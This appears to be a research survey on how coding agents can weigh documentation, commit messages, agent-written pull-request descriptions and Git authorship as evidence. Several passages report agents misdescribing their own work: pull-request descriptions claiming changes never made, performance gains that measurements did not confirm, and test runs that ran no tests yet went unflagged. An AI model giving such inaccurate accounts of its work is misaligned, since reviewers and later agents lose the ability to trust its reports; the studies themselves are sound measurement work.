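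False alarms distort a measured error rate most when real errors are rare. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-3.5 to detect outdated comments and tested it on 1,000 hand-checked cases, half of them outdated. Its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the good comments. At that rate, it would report a 5% error rate in a project whose comments were all correct. On a much larger set with less careful labels, the implied false-alarm rate was only about 0.2%, so the model's true rate is uncertain.

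That larger set also gives a rough idea of how often a code change makes a comment obsolete, with 7,359 of 385,258 changes (1.9%) labeled as doing so. But the labels depend on whether developers rewrote the comment along with the code, so the figure mainly counts comments they remembered to update and largely misses the ones they forgot, which are the ones that mislead agents.

Radmanesh and colleagues then studied whether inconsistent comments are followed by bugs. In eight Apache Java projects, they traced bug fixes back to the commits that had introduced the bugs and compared these with an equal number of other commits. They used GPT-3.5 to check the comments on methods that had changed in the preceding seven days for inconsistencies. They report that the odds of a commit introducing a bug were 1.52 times as high where a comment was inconsistent. With a 14-day window, the odds were 1.14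 times as high.

The paper gives two conflicting sets of counts for the seven-day window. One yields an odds ratio of 1.52 and implies that 11.0% of the comments were inconsistent, while the other yields 1.42 and 5.8%. For one project, the paper reports an odds ratio of 2.44, but the counts give 0.24, which would mean that inconsistent comments went with fewer bugs. Even if the overall link between inconsistent comments and bugs is real, it may not be causal, because a programmer in a hurry is likely to forget to update the comment and also to make mistakes in the code.

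We can still calculate a likelihood ratio from this study, though it concerns bugs and not whether comments are true. By either set of counts, an inconsistent comment is about 1.4 times as likely when a change introduced a bug as when it didn't. Finding one would raise a 10% chance of a bug to about 13%, which is hardly worth acting on by itself.

An older study is more useful to an agent that has found a conflict between a comment and the code, because it counted how often each was wrong. According to Radmanesh and colleagues, iComment, a checker that Lin Tan and colleagues published in 2007, found 60 such conflicts in four large projects, including Linux and Mozilla. All of them were about locks or about which functions may call which. In 27 cases the comment was bad, and in the other 33 the comment was correct and the code had a bug. Programmers probably take unusual care over comments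 about locks, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. But code doesn't show what a program was supposed to do, and an agent that always sided with it would have changed 33 correct comments to match bugs.

### Commit messages, issue labels and test names

Good error rates for commit messages are hard to find. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *CodeFuse-CommitEval* to test whether language models can spot a message that doesn't match its change. They found that existing collections consisted almost entirely of matching pairs, so they had a model falsify real messages, for instance by turning "add" into "remove" or by inventing an extra change. The share of false messages in their data results from this design and can't be used to estimate the share in real projects.

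To filter the real commit messages, they had the model write its own message for each of 50,000 commits, and they dropped the 17,840 (36%) whose original message it did not rate as equivalent. That 36% is not an error rate, because a message that explains why somebody made a change can be true and still differ from a summary of what changed.

The better-known figures on commit messages concern vagueness. Zhang and colleagues cite a study, which they credit to Tian and colleagues, in which about 44% of messages in five open-source projects lacked sufficient detail. They also cite a study of more than 23,000 projects in which 14% of messages were blank. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) gives the same 44% for messages that leave out what changed or why, but credits it to Imtiaz and colleagues. A message such as "fix stuff" contains almost no information, so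 it can't mislead the agent much.

A commit message can also be true but incomplete. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Kim Herzig and Andreas Zeller, who found that up to 20% of bug fixes contained several unrelated changes. A message that accurately describes the bug fix may leave out the other changes in the commit.

Issue labels are often wrong. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) manually reviewed more than 7,000 issue reports from five open-source projects and found that 33.8% of those filed as bugs were about something else, such as a new feature or a documentation change. Many of the reporters may have described their problem accurately but chosen the wrong category, so the figure applies only to the label, not to the report's text.

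None of these studies covers test names. A checker such as DOCER would be little help, because it looks for names that no longer exist, and a misleading test name still exists. The assertion is usually a few lines below the name, so an agent can read it instead of guessing.

### What agents say about their own changes

Coding agents now write many of the descriptions that other agents read. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and classed 406 of the descriptions (1.7%) as clearly inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

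Their detector used three rough signs: whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. On 600 pull requests that the researchers labelled by hand, 74% of the detector's flags were correct, and it caught 55% of the real mismatches. If those rates held for all the pull requests, the true number of mismatches would be about 550, or 2.4%. This correction is rough because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores rather than to be representative.

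In 45.4% of 432 partial or clear mismatches, the description claimed a change that the agent had not made, so it was wrong when written. Another 22.0% of the descriptions left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate.

Reviewers seem to catch many of the false descriptions, or at least to reject the changes that come with them. Projects merged 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the rest, so only about 0.6% of merged pull requests had a clear mismatch. An agent that reads only merged pull requests will see fewer false descriptions than one that reads them all.

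A description can match the change exactly and still be wrong about its effect. Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026), in *Below the Stopwatch*, tested pull requests in which agents claimed to make software faster or lighter. For each one, a separate agent that could see the code but not the claim wrote a program to exercise the changed part, and the researchers timed that program before and after the change. Of 82 pull requests, 32 made the program faster, 28 made no clear difference and 22 made it slower. One agent's description correctly stated its intention in switching a photo application to ready-made thumbnails, but the test program took 11 times as long after the change, apparently because the new code kept listing the contents of a folder.

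These results may be too harsh. Some of the agents had promised to save memory, not time, and a test program written without knowledge of the claim might miss the conditions in which the change helps. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better results for 30 performance fixes that projects had accepted. Of these, 18 delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, 3 delivered less, and 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Among 23 rejected fixes, only 6 claims held up. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because Qi and colleagues selected them differently and gave the rejected fixes only a three-run pilot test.

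Across these samples, the promised improvement appeared in 26% to 60% of cases. Both studies have weaknesses, but an agent should still trust another agent's account of what it changed far more than its account of what the change achieved.

A benchmark in a pull request's description might justify a little more trust. In Sehgal and colleagues' sample, 8 of the 32 faster pull requests cited a benchmark, compared with 6 of the other 50, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2. But 5 of the 6 pull requests that offered no evidence were also faster, which shows that groups this small support only weak conclusions.

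### From error rates to evidential weight

Most of these figures are error rates, so an agent can turn them into likelihood ratios only if it can roughly estimate how likely the claim was beforehand.

Names in instruction files are the easiest case. In Treude and Baltes's sample, the odds that a name was still in the code were 17,818 to 230, or about 77 to 1. If an agent would have given a 1% chance that a function with exactly that name existed before reading the file, the reference has a likelihood ratio of more than 7,000, leaving aside names that were never real. People rarely write a name as specific as send_risk_lookup by accident. Units are different because there are only a few to choose from, and a wrong one looks as natural as the right one. The 0.9 and 0.15 for the timeout's docstring are still guesses.

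| Artifact | Measured rate | What the researchers counted | What it can say about a likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| README or wiki | 3.9% of references in popular projects, 2.7% in Google's (Tan and colleagues) | Names that were in the code at the document's last update and have since gone | High for the existence of a specific name; nothing for behaviour |
| Instruction file | 1.27% of references, perhaps 0.8% after inspection (Treude and Baltes) | Names that were in the code at the file's first commit and have since gone | In the thousands for an unusual name; nothing for behaviour |
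| Instruction files and other AI configuration | 73.8% never modified (Denisov-Blanch and colleagues) | Files with no edits after the first commit | Nothing, since an unedited file may be correct |
| Comment or docstring | No dependable rate; 14–19% of functions flagged (*DocPrism*) | Functions that a model considered inconsistent with their documentation | Nothing until somebody measures the false alarms |
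| Comment that conflicts with code | 27 of 60 comments bad (iComment) | Conflicts about locks and function calls | Little reason to assume that the comment is the faulty side |
| Commit message | About 44% lacking detail, 14% blank; no natural rate of false ones | Missing information | Close to 1 for a vague message; unknown for a specific one |
| Issue label | 33.8% of "bugs" misfiled (Herzig and colleagues) | Reports whose label did not fit on manual reading | Odds of about 2 to 1 that a "bug" is one; the ratio depends on how common bugs are among all issues |
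| Agent's pull-request description | 1.7% clearly mismatched, 0.4–8.7% by agent (Gong and colleagues) | Poor fit between the description and the files changed | Probably high for what changed; nothing for whether it works |
| Agent's performance claim | 32 of 82 faster (Sehgal and colleagues); 18 of 30 merged fixes delivered (Qi and colleagues) | Measured effect of the change | Unknown without a comparison group; a benchmark may add a factor of about 2 |
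| Test name | Not covered by these studies | – | Unknown; the assertion is better evidence |

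## Claims that were true when written

The docstring that gives the timeout in milliseconds may have been correct when it was written. The newer commit message supports this, because describing timeouts as now in seconds implies that they used to be in another unit. The agent then has to estimate whether the docstring's claim is still true. Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, studied the general question of how likely a true proposition is to remain true at a later time.

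### Edits and calendar age

A claim about code becomes false when somebody changes what it describes, so the agent should count the relevant edits since the claim was written and use its age only as a rough substitute. A docstring from 2016 is as accurate as it was then if nobody has changed the function or anything it uses, but one from last month may be wrong if three people have rewritten the function since. The exception is a claim about something outside the repository, such as the largest request that another company's server accepts. That claim can become false without any edit to the repository, and its age may be the only available guide to whether it still holds.

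A simple model turns the count into a probability. Suppose each relevant edit has the same chance q of making the docstring false without anyone updating it, and that the edits are independent. Then:

P(still true after n edits) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If each edit has a probability q = 0.05 of making the docstring false, the chance that it still holds after 20 edits is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. The chance drops below one half at the fourteenth edit. The result depends heavily on q. After 20 edits, the chance would be 0.82 if q were 0.01 and 0.12 if q were 0.10.

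The probability q is the chance that an edit changes the thing described, multiplied by the chance that nobody then corrects the text. If one edit in eight changes the thing described and people fail to correct the text after 40% of those edits, q is 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05.

The best evidence on the second factor concerns file paths. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) tracked 44,732 claims in instruction files, each naming a file or folder that existed when the claim was written. Developers later moved or deleted the file or folder named in 1,151 of them. They corrected or removed 61% of these stale claims, usually in the same commit as the code change, and only 8% of the corrections took more than 30 days. The other 39% were still in place at the end of the study, a median of 59 days after they became false. Claims that developers don't fix in the same commit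 as the code change often stay uncorrected.

Comments seem to follow the same pattern. Radmanesh and colleagues cite an older analysis of three open-source systems in which 97% of comment changes came in the same revision as the corresponding code change, though this doesn't mean that 97% of code changes came with a comment change. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 63.2% of pull requests written by AI changed code without changing the documentation. The share was 55.2% for new features and 77.5% for refactorings, which are meant to reorganise code without changing its behaviour. Many of these changes needed no new documentation, so 63.2% isn't a rate of missed corrections, but refactorings are the kind of change that leaves old names and paths in the documentation.

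Relevant edits can be hard to identify because they may be in another file. *We Must Have Missed This Comment* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for Linux kernel comments that name functions that no longer exist. Of 999 references that the tool traced back to an original function, 60.5% pointed to code in a different file from the comment. In most of those cases, an agent that counted only edits to the comment's own file would have missed the relevant ones.

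### Where the model fails

Some edits are more likely than others to make a docstring false. Suppose half of a project's docstrings describe settled code and are never falsified by edits, while the other half describe code in flux and have a 10% chance of being falsified by each edit. The average risk per edit starts at 5%, as before, but 56% of the docstrings are still true after 20 edits, instead of 36%. Most of those describe settled code, so the twenty-first edit carries a risk of only about 1%. A claim that has already stayed true through many edits therefore deserves more trust than the simple formula implies.

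Ghimire and Damian's data show a similar pattern. Half of the stale claims they could date had become false within 20 days of being written, and 34% within a week. These times are short partly because the study was short. The paper's figures imply that it followed each claim for about 2.6 months on average. But if claims had failed at a constant daily rate, no more than about 9% of the failures would have come in the first week. They suggest that developers were still reorganising the code when they wrote the file. The study measured time in days, so its data can't show whether early edits were riskier or just more numerous.

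A single refactoring can also falsify many claims at once. Suppose 20 docstrings about timeouts each have a 0.36 chance of still being right. The chance that all 20 are right is about one in a billion if they become wrong independently, but 0.36 if the only thing that could falsify them is a project-wide change of units that would falsify them all. An agent that finds one docstring with the old unit should therefore suspect every other docstring about timeouts that predates the commit that changed the units, though it has learned little about the project's installation guide.

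The model also assumes that a claim was true when written, and some never were. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules in instruction files about which parts of a program may import which others. They confirmed that existing code already broke 33 of the rules on the day they were written, whereas only four rules held at first and failed later. An agent therefore learns almost nothing from a rule's age about whether the code follows it.

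Even the date of a line can mislead. Sun and colleagues found a kernel comment, dated 2021 in the repository's history, that named a function developers had renamed in 2018. Somebody had probably copied the text from an older file.

### What a stale claim is still good for

A stale claim is still evidence about the code's past, which sometimes explains its present state. One kernel comment justified an early exit from a function by referring to hw_perf_group_sched_in(), which no longer exists. Sun and colleagues found that hw_perf_group_sched_in() was in the same file when a developer wrote the comment in January 2010, and that another commit removed the function that April. Without it, the condition for the early exit could never be met, so for more than fifteen years the kernel contained a line of code that never ran. They submitted a patch to delete both the comment and the line.

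The old name was useful because it could be looked up in the repository's history. Of 869 stale references traced forward through renamings, splits and deletions, 534 led to at least one successor function that still existed. Without the history, the language model proposing corrections reproduced only 110 of its 869 original suggestions.

In the timeout example, the docstring is good evidence that the unit used to be milliseconds, but the commit message implies that too. The agent needs to know whether the change to seconds is still in force. If it isn't, perhaps because somebody reversed it, the docstring should give milliseconds. If it is, the docstring will still give milliseconds unless somebody corrected it. Suppose people leave units uncorrected as often as they left paths uncorrected in Ghimire and Damian's study, 39% of the time. The docstring is then 1/0.39, or about 2.6, times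 as likely to give milliseconds if the change is no longer in force as it is if the change still stands. That is much weaker evidence than the ratio of 6 it had before the agent read the commit message. A wrong path produces an error that somebody may notice, so people probably overlook wrong units more often, and the true ratio would be closer to 1.

Some claims can't go stale because they are explicitly about the past. A kernel comment recording that a function began to use a certain lock in November 1999 remains true whatever the function does now. Among 200 comments that Sun and colleagues reviewed by hand, their tool had flagged nine of this kind, and none of the nine needed correcting.

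### Three stale lines in 732 runs

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, tested what agents do with claims that have expired. They looked for real lines in the instruction files of active projects that had been correct until a developer moved some code. Each line also had to ask the agent to do something, so that they could see whether it complied. Three lines met all their criteria:

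- In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, AGENTS.md gave the command "pytest tests/ifds" for one group of tests. Developers had moved those tests to another folder in July 2026.
- In cog, which packages machine-learning models, the file named the location of a piece of code that developers had since moved.
- In aghub, a project in the Rust language, the file listed the steps for adding a component and put the new code in a folder that no longer existed. A second instruction file in the project already had the right location.

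After the lines became false, developers edited these files 2, 13 and 4 times without correcting those lines. A recent edit to a file is therefore weak evidence that somebody checked the rest of it.

The researchers planted small bugs in the three projects to create 22 repair tasks. They gave an agent three versions of each task, with the line left stale, corrected to the new path, or removed, and changed nothing else. They ran Claude Code with two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and repeated each combination five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs.

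| Stale line | Runs using the old path: line left stale | Line corrected | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The differences depended mostly on whether the task led the agent to what the line described. Every pyflow task ended with running the tests, so the agent needed a test command and used the one it had. In aghub, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report mentioned only the general area. When the report named the faulty function, Haiku went there in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20, even though the report also gave Sonnet the function's current module. In cog, the bugs were near the code that the stale line described, but no repair required that code, and agents had the right file within two tool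 calls.

Agents rarely said where they got an old path. In only 2 of the 133 runs that used one did the agent cite the instruction file first. In the others, someone reading the log would see the agent try to enter a missing folder for no apparent reason.

#### A test run without tests

The pyflow command's failure was easy to miss. The test tool couldn't find the folder, ran no tests and ended with an error code. But the agents had shortened its output by passing it to "tail", which prints only the last few lines it receives. When two programs are joined like this, the shell normally reports the result of the second one, and "tail" had succeeded. In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these calls as errors.

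The agent could usually read the message that no tests had run, though Haiku suppressed error messages in 16 of its 38 runs on the old path. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the finished repair tested nothing. This never happened with the corrected command.

Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls with the stale command, about a third more than the 5.8 it needed with the corrected one. This was the only difference in effort that Mehtiyev and colleagues could detect for a whole project, and it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. Haiku's runs varied too much to show an effect either way. In aghub, the stale line added about two calls per task for each model when the bug report was vague and almost none when it named the function.

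None of this affected the success rate. Agents fixed the bug in 79 of 80 pyflow runs with the stale command and 79 of 80 with the corrected one. In four of the eight pyflow tasks, Sonnet produced exactly the same patch in all 15 runs, whatever the instruction file contained. Someone who evaluated only the finished code would have concluded that the stale line did no harm.

Agents usually got past the problem within a few calls, mostly by searching the repository, and reached the right place in 130 of the 133 runs. But only 21 of the 133 final replies mentioned the mismatch, and none suggested correcting the line. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Whether an agent reported a problem seems to have depended partly on when it found it. When the bug report named the function, Sonnet usually discovered that the test folder was missing while checking its repair, and it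 reported this in 17 of 20 runs. When the bug report was vague, Sonnet discovered this earlier, while reproducing the bug, and reported it in none of 20 runs. The agents had been asked to fix a bug, not to maintain documentation, so they did nothing wrong by leaving the file alone, though this meant the next agent would meet the same line.

Deleting a stale line only partly solves the problem. With the line deleted from aghub, agents still guessed the old folder from the layout of the code in a quarter of runs. Removing the stale test command from pyflow saved Sonnet no calls, because it then had to work out how to run the tests itself.

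Three lines are too few to separate the influence of the kind of instruction from that of the project it came from, and both models are from the same company. The small effect also reflects the kind of claim tested. An agent that uses a path that no longer exists will eventually get an error and learn that the path is wrong. It would get no such error from an outdated unit for a timeout or from stale coding conventions, which Xu and Wu found agents following even when the existing code contradicted them.

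### Tying a claim to its code

An agent could avoid guessing how many relevant edits there have been if each claim carried a record of the code it was checked against. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) presents a tool that keeps such records using hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Any change to the contents changes the hash, except in cases too rare to matter.

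Suppose a function in a module called client takes the timeout and passes it to another module, transport, which does the waiting. Transport in turn uses a module called clock. An agent has just tested that the timeout is in milliseconds and wants to record the result. Assay works as follows:

1. It groups the project's files into modules, one for each folder, and computes a hash of each module's contents.
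2. It reads the import statements to learn which modules depend on which. The *dependency cone* of client is client itself plus everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. Here that means client, transport and clock.
3. It computes a *cone hash* for each module, starting from those that depend on nothing. The cone hash of clock covers only its own contents. The cone hash of transport combines the contents of transport with the cone hash of clock, and the cone hash of client combines the contents of client with the cone hash of transport. Modules that depend on each other in a circle share one cone hash.
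4. It runs the test and stores the claim with the command, the result and the current cone hash of client.
5. Whenever somebody wants to rely on the claim, it computes the cone hash again. If the new hash matches the stored one, the claim is fresh. If not, the claim is stale and needs another test.

If a developer makes transport count in seconds, the cone hash changes because the contents of transport are part of its input. A hash of client alone would stay the same, since nobody has edited client, and the claim would wrongly pass as fresh. A hash of the whole repository would also catch the change, but it would mark the claim stale after a spelling correction in an unrelated module. Adding a dependency changes the cone hash too, because somebody has to add an import statement to a file already in the cone.

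Tiwari and colleagues measured the difference on five public projects. They gave each module one claim, treated four randomly chosen modules as edited, and averaged the number of claims that needed another check over 100 draws. With a hash of the whole repository, every claim needed another check in every draw.

| Project | Modules | Claims to recheck with cone hashes | Necessary rechecks missed by hashing each module alone |
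|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 22.7% |
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 27.8% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 67.6% |
| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 45.7% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 29.3% |

The savings depend on how a project's modules depend on each other. Most of FastAPI's modules are small documentation examples that nothing else uses, so a random edit seldom affects other claims. But developers don't edit at random, and the module they edited most over the previous 90 days was FastAPI's central package, with 38 commits. An edit there makes the claims about 177 of the 195 modules stale, so in everyday use cone hashing would probably save less than the 7.9% suggests.

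In the decay model, a matching cone hash means that n is zero, so the claim deserves the same weight as on the day of the test, but no more. A docstring that was wrong from the start stays fresh until someone changes the code. A stale claim may still be true, since even reformatting a file changes its hash.

The cone can be incomplete. Assay finds imports in most languages by matching text patterns, which miss modules that a program chooses at runtime. The cone also excludes changes on somebody else's server. Tiwari and colleagues did not test the tool with agents, so nobody knows whether agents work better with it. The claims Assay handles now are mostly results of checks, such as passing tests, and they list binding documentation to code as a future extension.

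Assay does have a rule relevant to the pyflow problem. It records how many tests ran, and its pre-merge check fails if that number is lower than in earlier evidence, unless a person has approved the change. A command that ran no tests would probably not have counted as a successful check.

### Do agents make use of such records?

In *EA-Graph*, Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) tested a related system with agents. They generated artificial projects in which an earlier session had verified 96 behaviours of a program against a reference version. They then gave the agent an updated reference with a few changed values and asked which of the 96 claims it could no longer support. About 17 were affected in each project. Checking for changes file by file would have flagged about 88, because many behaviours read different entries in the same tables. EA-Graph therefore ties each claim to the specific entries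 and pieces of logic that the behaviour uses, which is a finer division than Assay's folders.

Some agents received these anchored claims, some received prose notes recording that each behaviour had been checked and where, and others received nothing. The researchers scored them on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed claims and false alarms. With the smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the median score across seven projects was 1.00 with anchored claims, 0.27 with prose notes and 0.29 with no record. The larger Claude Sonnet 5 had a median of at least 0.97 in all three conditions, often because it reconstructed the old values from the program it was maintaining. The prose notes made no detectable difference to either model, presumably because knowing that somebody checked a claim doesn't help much without a record of what they checked it against.

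In 13 of the 14 sessions with anchored claims, the agent's answer matched the list that the tool had produced, so the experiment mainly shows that agents will use a good list when they have one. In the exception, a Haiku session reasoned its way into rejecting most of the tool's correct results and found only 22% of the affected claims. Another Haiku session identified every affected claim but then broke the program while trying to update it. The program had passed 520 of 576 checks before the update and passed none afterward.

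Hsu and colleagues also left some of the new values out of the update, so that nobody could tell whether the claims that depended on them still held. The correct answer for those claims was "unprovable" rather than "affected" or "unaffected". No agent in the 42 sessions invented a missing value.

GitHub's commercial coding assistant, Copilot, already uses a simpler version of this idea. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot stores facts it has learned about a repository with citations to the supporting code, checks those citations against the current branch before using a fact, and discards the facts after 28 days. The time limit is cruder than the decay model, but it eventually removes facts made false by changes outside the cited code.

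### Context from more than one revision

An agent can be misled by pieces of information that were each accurate at some point, if they come from different points in time. Many agents use indexing tools that, when asked about a function, return its source code and a list of the functions it calls. The source may come straight from the file, while the list comes from a database that takes a moment to update after an edit.

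Shi (2026), in *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment*, gives an example in which an edit renamed a function and updated its only caller. Just after the edit, the tool returned the caller's new source, with the new name, alongside a list of calls with the old name. Each half was correct for one version of the project, but no version had contained both. The agent might conclude that the renaming had broken something and start to repair it. A wholly outdated answer would be safer because it is consistent and the tool can label it as old.

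Shi proposes that the tool wait, report that it isn't ready, or return everything from one complete revision. In 150 trials without this rule, the tool gave one mixed answer and one that was invalid in another way, both within a millisecond of the edit. Neither problem occurred in 150 trials with the rule. Two other tools returned mixed answers in all 30 trials of the renaming example, although one needs a manual command to refresh its index and Shi queried it before running that command. These counts are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice, because Shi timed the queries to catch it. The trials also didn't include a language model, so they don't show how often an agent would be fooled.

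Recording which commit an answer came from doesn't solve the problem, because agents often work on changes they haven't committed yet. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that two agents can start from the same commit and have different uncommitted edits, so information that matches the commit may be out of date for both. It recommends comparing hashes of the files themselves. An agent that had just converted the timeout to seconds then wouldn't get its old docstring back from the index as if it were current.

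## Who wrote a claim, and how that can be known

A matching hash can show that the code hasn't changed since someone checked the docstring, but most docstrings have no such record, and some were wrong from the start. An agent could better judge that risk if it knew whether the writer understood the code and how often they had been right before. Git, which keeps most projects' history, gives a name for every line, but the name is weaker evidence than it looks.

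### What Git records about a line

Each commit contains a snapshot of the project's files, the identifier of the commit before it, a message, and a name, email address and date for both an author and a committer. The author wrote the change, and the committer added it to the history. They differ when, for example, a maintainer applies somebody else's patch.

Git takes a commit's author name and email address from settings on the user's own computer and doesn't check them. *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) describes the author field as free text, and points out that unrelated people commit as "root" and that impostors reuse well-known names. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) explains that an impostor only has to copy a developer's email address from a public project's log, enter it in their own Git settings and commit. GitHub then matches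 the address to the developer's account and displays that developer's profile as the author, but the commit doesn't appear in the developer's activity overview. In 2021, attackers put real developers' names on malicious commits to the source code of the PHP programming language.

Anyone can set the dates too, but the order of commits is better evidence. A commit's identifier is a hash that covers the identifier of the commit before it, so the earlier commit must have existed first. In the timeout example, if the commit that last changed the docstring is an ancestor of the one that announced seconds, the announcement is newer, whatever the dates are.

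The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file, and who wrote that commit. If it attributes the line about milliseconds to Ana, she may only have corrected a comma. The agent can make Git skip her commit and look further back, or ignore changes in spacing. According to Git's manual, the command follows lines across whole-file renames, but it needs extra options to find lines moved or copied from elsewhere, and these only recognise passages above a minimum length. The command also gives no information about deleted or replaced lines, according to an older copy of the manual, so it won't show whether the docstring once warned that the unit was about to change.

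Git blame shows which commit last changed the words and the name recorded on it. It can't show who first made the claim or whether that person had looked at the function. The kernel comment dated 2021 that named a function renamed in 2018 probably came from an older file.

### Signing a commit

GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* recommends digital signatures as the remedy for false names. Signing works as follows:

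1. The developer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and adds the public key to their GitHub account.
2. When the developer commits, Git uses the private key to compute a signature from the commit's contents. These include the names and the message and, through a hash, every file in the snapshot.
3. Git stores the signature inside the commit, just after the committer's details.
4. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the contents. If somebody has altered a single character, the check fails.
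5. GitHub makes this check and displays a "Verified" badge.

According to *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* (2024), GitHub checks a commit's signature when it first receives the commit and then keeps the result. The "Verified" badge therefore records a past check and its date.

A missing badge usually means only that nobody signed the commit. GitHub marks unsigned commits "Unverified" if the person they name has turned on vigilant mode, an optional setting. Sharma and Kancherla report that when one person signs a commit that names somebody else as its author, GitHub displays "Partially Verified" if the named author uses vigilant mode and "Verified" if not. A verified commit can therefore name an author who never saw it.

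Sigstore, a newer system, lets developers sign files without having to manage a long-lived key. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), the signer logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the file, and the system then enters the signature in a public log. The log records who signed the file but not how the file reached the reader.

### Who signs

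Mockus looked for signatures in World of Code, a research collection that mirrors public version-control data, and found them on 1.03 billion of its 5.87 billion commits (17.59%). Most of the authors involved never signed anything themselves, so a signed commit does not necessarily have a confirmed author.

GitHub's *About commit signature verification* explains that when people edit files on its website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key and marks it as verified. Mockus found this key on commits by 30.4 million authors, and a second platform's key on commits by 12.6 million. These two keys account for 95.9% of all the pairings between a key and an author. He classed any key that appeared with more than 50 authors as shared, and sorted the authors into tiers of trust:

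| Tier | Evidence for the author's identity | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | No signed commit | 30,638,625 | 49.0% |
| T1 | Signatures from platform keys only | 31,475,971 | 50.3% |
| T2 | A personal key | 465,398 | 0.74% |
| T3 | A personal key and a link to the author of a scholarly paper | 966, also counted in T2 | under 0.01% |

A platform's signature is still useful because it shows that the platform handled the commit. It depends on the platform's login system rather than on a key the author controls.

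The 0.74% figure is uncertain. Mockus defines T2 as requiring a link between the key and a real-world identity, such as an email address, but his count includes everyone with a personal key. He looked up 398 of these keys on a public key server and found 78, of which 39 carried an email address that matched the author. That confirms only about a tenth of the sample, though many people never upload their keys to such a server. The count probably also misses some people, because it doesn't yet cover the newer SSH keys.

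A personal key does not always belong to one person. Mockus found 86,929 keys used to sign under exactly two author names. In most cases the names were variants of one person's name, but for 23,156 keys (27%) he found nothing connecting the two names and concluded that two people shared the key.

The share of commits with a personal signature is closer to what an agent reading a line needs than the share of authors with a key. Sharma and Kancherla left out bots and commits made on GitHub's website, and found verified signatures on about 10% of commits in 60 popular repositories. The rate was 28.35% in security projects and 2.55% in machine-learning projects.

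At such rates, a missing signature is hardly suspicious. If a developer signs 10% of their commits and an impostor can never produce a valid signature, an unsigned commit is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely from an impostor as from the developer. If they sign 98%, the ratio is 1/0.02, or 50. Mockus proposes a test along these lines. When the person named on a commit has an established key, the commit is suspect if it is unsigned or signed with an unfamiliar key.

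Signers also differ from authors in general. In a sample of the collection, 99.52% of signers were classed as ordinary, identifiable developers, against 94.37% of all authors. Names generated by the user's computer made up 0.005% of signers and 2.40% of authors. If comments in signed commits turned out to be more accurate, the reason might be that careful people are more likely to sign. An agent could still use the correlation, but it would weaken as more tools signed commits automatically for their users.

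### From a name to a weight

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) explains that a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a text and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the text is complete or true. If a developer gets a unit wrong in a docstring and signs it, the signature will still be valid.

In the Bovens-Hartmann model, a name can affect the weight of a claim only by changing r, the probability that the source is reliable. Suppose the agent has seen enough of Ana's comments to give her an r of 0.9, and it gives unknown contributors 0.5. If a is 0.5 and the prior odds are even, as before, a docstring from Ana would make the agent 95% sure of the unit, and one from a stranger would make it 75% sure.

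Knowing that Ana wrote the docstring therefore helps the agent a good deal, but a signature proving it may add little when the commit already carries her name. Suppose 98% of unsigned commits under her name are really hers, and the rest come from people with an r of 0.5. The average r is 0.892, which gives a ratio of 17.5 and a probability of 94.6%. A signature would raise that probability to 95%. On a stranger's docstring, a signature would change nothing, because the agent would know only that the same stranger held the key.

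These figures assume that whoever used Ana's name was an ordinary programmer with the wrong settings. Someone trying to get a false claim accepted would use her name where readers rely on her, and proof of authorship would be much more useful in that case.

The agent still needs a reason to give Ana 0.9. The best reason is a track record of past claims that somebody has checked against the code. Shared keys and accounts can make that record unreliable, because it is only useful if the claims under a name came from one source. The commit history also helps show whether an author knew the code they were describing. If they added the docstring in the same commit as the function, they could see which unit it used. Ana's general competence is less relevant if she has only ever tidied the comments in that file.

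Accountability works less directly, by giving the writer a reason to take care. Kainan and Hershman observe that code review relies on a colleague who can answer questions later, but once an agent's session ends, there is nobody to ask. Some projects handle this by making a person answerable. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes one that treats the human directing the work as its author, however much of the code an agent produced. That person is then responsible for the docstrings, but may never have read them.

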